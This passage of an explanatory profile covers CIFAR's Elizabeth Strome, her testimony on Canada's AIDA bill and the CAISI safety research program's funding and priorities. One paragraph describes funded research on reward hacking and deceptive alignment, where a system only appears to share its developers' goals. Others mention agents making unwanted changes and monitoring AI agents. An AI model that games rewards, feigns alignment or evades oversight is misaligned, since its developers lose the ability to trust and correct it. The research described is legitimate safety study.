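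She gave no examples or figures for this claim. Her point about foreign markets also depends on Canada's rules being compatible with those of its trading partners. The European Union's law was built around the risk an AI system poses, and Canada's around its impact. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who supported the bill, testified in the same session that how the two could work together still needed thought.

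Her second priority was flexibility. She wanted officials to be able to change the rules as the technology changed, and to keep consulting the public while they wrote them. A member asked about a CIFAR policy brief by Gillian Hadfield, a regulation expert who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Strome took from it that regulators, who were then many steps behind the technology, should try to stay "just one step behind" it.

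The third was investment in qualified staff and computers. Brad Vis, a Conservative member, doubted that a government that had struggled to run its own payroll could regulate AI. Strome suggested bringing in legal scholars and scientists, temporarily or case by case. Yoshua Bengio, who was also testifying, agreed but thought it would be faster to work with outside organizations that already tested AI systems for dangers.

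She argued for spending on computing power on safety grounds as well as economic ones. She said researchers need a lot of it to find the weaknesses in advanced AI systems, and Canadian academics "literally don't have access" to it. Companies were mostly renting it from American cloud providers. She added that Canada had dropped from 15th to 23rd in the world for AI infrastructure in the Global AI Index. CIFAR's own researchers would benefit from such spending, but she is right that finding these weaknesses takes a lot of computing power.

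### Her answers to the committee

Strome called the government's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI an important first step that "can't be the last step", and said Canada needed "much firmer and clearer rules". When Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked which principles should govern all AI, she named fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy, and said there was already broad international agreement on them.

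She was less convincing on countries that might ignore such rules. Vis asked whether heavy regulation would hold Canada back if China and Russia did not apply the same safeguards. Strome pointed out that Chinese officials had taken part in Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, and said "we have to remain optimistic". But attending a summit does not oblige a government to restrain its AI developers. Bengio told Vis more bluntly that nothing yet known could fully guarantee safety, and that Canada should prepare countermeasures as a matter of national security.

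The other three witnesses all asked for changes to the bill:

- Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill, wanted it to cover harms to groups and to democracy, as well as to individuals.
- Régis wanted a more independent commissioner and a stronger role for human rights.
- Bengio wanted developers of the most powerful systems to register them and show that they were safe before finishing or releasing them.

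Most of Strome's advice was about how the government should carry out the law, and she did not ask for any specific amendment. She said the country was "on the right track" if regulators stayed flexible. CIFAR gets much of its AI money through the department behind the bill, which may have made her cautious, but Bengio's institute also receives federal money and he was willing to ask for changes.

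She had only a small part in writing AIDA. Asked whether the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy had informed the bill, she said "not directly". The federal advisory council she sat on had discussed the bill, and the three national institutes had been able to offer advice.

### The case for starting again

Nine days later the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard from Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry and founder of the Centre for Digital Rights. He said that AIDA needed "a complete restart", according to the committee's *Evidence, Number 111* (2024). He said the government had drafted it without consulting the public and had then relied too heavily on industry's views. He wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from Bill C-27 and start over with an open consultation. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, also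 wanted it taken out of the bill and improved through public consultation.

Balsillie also saw a conflict of interest in the industry department, which was promoting and funding AI while writing the rules for it. He said it funded AI projects for supporters of AIDA, including Bengio. He did not mention Strome in his opening statement, but his objection also applies to her because she was speaking for an organization the department funds. This is a reason to look for independent support for her claims, though it does not make them wrong.

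Strome and Balsillie disagreed mainly about when to consult and how much to leave to officials. Strome thought the government could consult the public while it developed the regulations. Balsillie thought that was too late, because Parliament would already have given the department what he called a "blank cheque". Perkins had used the same phrase at Strome's hearing. He warned that a law could take five to ten years to come back to Parliament, so members could not count on fixing a bad one quickly.

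That delay can support either side, because if Parliament rarely returns to a subject, it has good reason both to get the law right the first time and to let regulators update the details. Strome's approach suited fast-changing technology better, but it was weaker on accountability, because a flexible law gives officials more power and she did not say who should check them. An independent commissioner, which Régis, Cofone, Tessono and Balsillie all wanted, would have partly addressed this without slowing the rules down much.

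Canada neither passed AIDA nor started over on it. The committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament and all its unfinished government bills, so AIDA died with the rest of Bill C-27, as DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) explains. In June 2025 the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported that the new government had not said whether it would revive AIDA or propose something similar. A year later the government introduced a new privacy bill, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

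### How the CAISI Research Program works

While AIDA was stalled, the government announced the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) on 12 November 2024 to study AI risks, with $50 million over five years. CAISI funds research, tests AI systems and advises the government, but it has no power to regulate, so it could not replace the law Strome had asked for.

CIFAR received $27 million, more than half of the budget, for the CAISI Research Program. According to Brooks (2024) in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, CIFAR builds a community of safety researchers across the country, while the National Research Council, the government's research organization, runs projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. Researchers propose the projects in CIFAR's part. The council had started 13 projects by late 2025, including work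 on detecting deepfakes and on the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025).

In March 2025 Strome told Brooks that this arrangement set Canada apart. She said other countries were doing their safety work "solely within government", while CIFAR's researchers complemented the work of officials. This overstated the contrast, since by that summer Britain's AI Security Institute was leading an international fund for outside researchers, and CAISI contributed $1 million to it through CIFAR.

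CIFAR appointed Régis and Nicolas Papernot, who both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, to lead the science, a role Strome does not share. Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on privacy and security in machine learning. He and Régis also chair the programme's Research Council. Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, says the council would meet monthly to set priorities and make funding decisions.

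*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists Strome as one of the council's nine other members. The rest are four researchers, three managers from the national institutes and an official from the National Research Council. She therefore has a say in the council's decisions, along with ten other people. She probably also has some responsibility for running the programme, because CIFAR counts it as part of the Strategy's portfolio. According to the University of Toronto, Strome gave the opening and closing remarks at a CIFAR online talk on AI safety, where the co-directors explained their plans.

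### What the money has paid for

The first awards, announced in June 2025, were ten one-year Catalyst Grants of $100,000 each. Each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes all ten.

One of them, CIPHER, is a tool for detecting foreign interference. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI that can analyse several kinds of media with the judgment of human experts. They plan to give the tool to civil society groups around the world to use against misinformation.

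In another project, Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is applying safety methods from aviation to chemistry laboratories that run their own experiments. His design has a recorder like an aircraft's black box, several AI agents that watch for danger, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions.

The programme draws on a small field, so some of the same people advise it and receive its money. Sheila McIlraith, a member of the Research Council, won one of the first ten grants. So did Bengio, who led the international scientific report that CIFAR used as its first guide to priorities. CIFAR did not explain in its announcement of the grants how the council handled McIlraith's application. She may have left the room, as members commonly do in such cases.

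Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reported that CIFAR added two larger Solution Networks in November 2025, at $700,000 each. One is working on ways to protect courts from AI-generated evidence, and the other is addressing AI models that treat some dialects unfairly. They brought the programme to 12 projects and $2.4 million, the totals CIFAR announced in its January 2026 review. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) summarizes that review.

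Two more rounds soon followed. By the end of March 2026, more than a quarter of the way through CAISI's five years, the programme had awarded roughly $4.4 million, about a sixth of its $27 million. A slow start is normal for a new research fund, and some of the remaining money probably pays for staff, training and work at the institutes. The January review also describes a Mila project on companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study of 11 leading AI models, neither of which is among the 12.

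### Which risks come first?

In February 2025 the co-directors said the programme would begin with current and emerging harms rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. These harms include deepfakes, misinformation, discrimination and threats to privacy. The co-directors also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to save money and keep the focus on safety, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025).

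CIFAR's review eleven months later had a longer list, which included bias, disinformation and cyberattacks, but also "the loss of human control and oversight" as AI systems become more autonomous. This is probably a smaller change of direction than the wording suggests, because loss of control does not have to threaten humanity. It could mean a coding agent that makes changes its user did not want, and one of the first ten grants was for helping software engineers keep control of such tools. Bengio's grant was for a system to monitor AI agents, and Hadfield's was for aligning AI with human values.

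CIFAR made its clearest move towards research on control in February 2026, when it funded four projects through the British-led fund. Each received $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a system that has learned to misbehave. His examples include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and deceptive alignment, in which it only appears to share their goals. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is trying to estimate the chance of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them.

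CIFAR continued to fund work on the earlier topics. The next month it awarded over $1 million to eight projects on sociotechnical problems, which arise from how people and institutions use AI (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke at CIFAR's AI safety school in June 2026. He considers much of the talk of existential risk unrealistic, according to CIFAR (2026). Bengio, by contrast, had told the industry committee that AI more capable than humans might be only a few years away and that this was "extremely worrying".

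Strome has not publicly taken a side between them. Her comments on risk have mostly been about how little people understand the most advanced systems, and about what these systems could do to society. In BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, published after CAISI's launch, she said researchers still had to learn how AI systems reach decisions and develop capabilities, and why they make things up. She expected the institute to focus on large, systemic risks, such as disinformation that weakens democracy and destabilizes institutions.

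In March 2025 she told Brooks that people were starting to understand the "significant risks associated with the most powerful AI systems", and that safety had become "a new area of focus". CIFAR's funded safety programme was new, but she had talked about safety research in Parliament a year earlier. Later in 2025, when Canada joined the British-led fund, BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* quoted her saying that "few challenges are more urgent" than making AI safe, predictable and beneficial.

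Her language has therefore become more urgent, but not much more specific. In her testimony and these interviews, she did not estimate when AI might match human abilities, discuss human extinction or call for limits on how powerful AI systems may become. Her position fits someone who has to work with researchers on both sides, but it makes it hard to tell how she would divide the money if she alone decided.

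In her interview with the Helmholtz Association, probably from 2026, she said "our goal is to truly understand these systems", and that building the largest models should not be an end in itself. This suits a country that cannot match American spending, but the need for computers that she described in 2024 remains, because researchers need a lot of computing power, and access to other companies' models, to study systems they did not build. The government had promised $2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget, but Lowey reported that Papernot told the February 2025 webinar this was "really just keeping us afloat".

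### Sovereignty and partners abroad

Strome has consistently argued for international cooperation, though the partners she emphasizes have changed. In 2024 she told the industry committee that Canada could work with the United States, Britain and the other G7 countries, and that countries could coordinate their rules even if their laws differed. Later that year she told BetaKit that the federal government had to lead CAISI because the work needed diplomats and policy experts as well as scientists.

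CAISI belongs to an international network of safety institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content, and Canada has helped test AI models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

By September 2026 Strome was talking more about allies outside North America. She told Be Giant that Canada could not invest on the scale of the United States or China, and that partnerships with "like-minded middle powers" were critical. She said sovereignty means "having the capability to do the things you want to do", which does not always mean doing them alone.

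This is a sensible definition for a country of Canada's size, but it leaves open which capabilities Canada has to control itself. The American cloud services she described in 2024 let Canadian companies build AI, at least while the providers were willing to sell to them. Frosst offered a stricter test at CIFAR's safety school. CIFAR reported that he compared AI to Canada's nuclear industry, which imports parts but operates under Canadian oversight, and warned against relying on a few foreign suppliers who could cut off access. By that test, having several partners helps only if Canada can keep its systems running when one of them withdraws.

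Strome sees health care as one of Canada's best opportunities, because the country's public system and diverse population produce data that could be useful elsewhere. She told Be Giant that patient privacy was "paramount" and that any use of the data would require consent. She also said Canadian researchers were at the forefront of AI methods that protect privacy. Papernot, who works on such methods, had been more cautious in 2025. Lowey reported that he had warned that existing privacy technology was not enough to protect health data from general-purpose AI systems.
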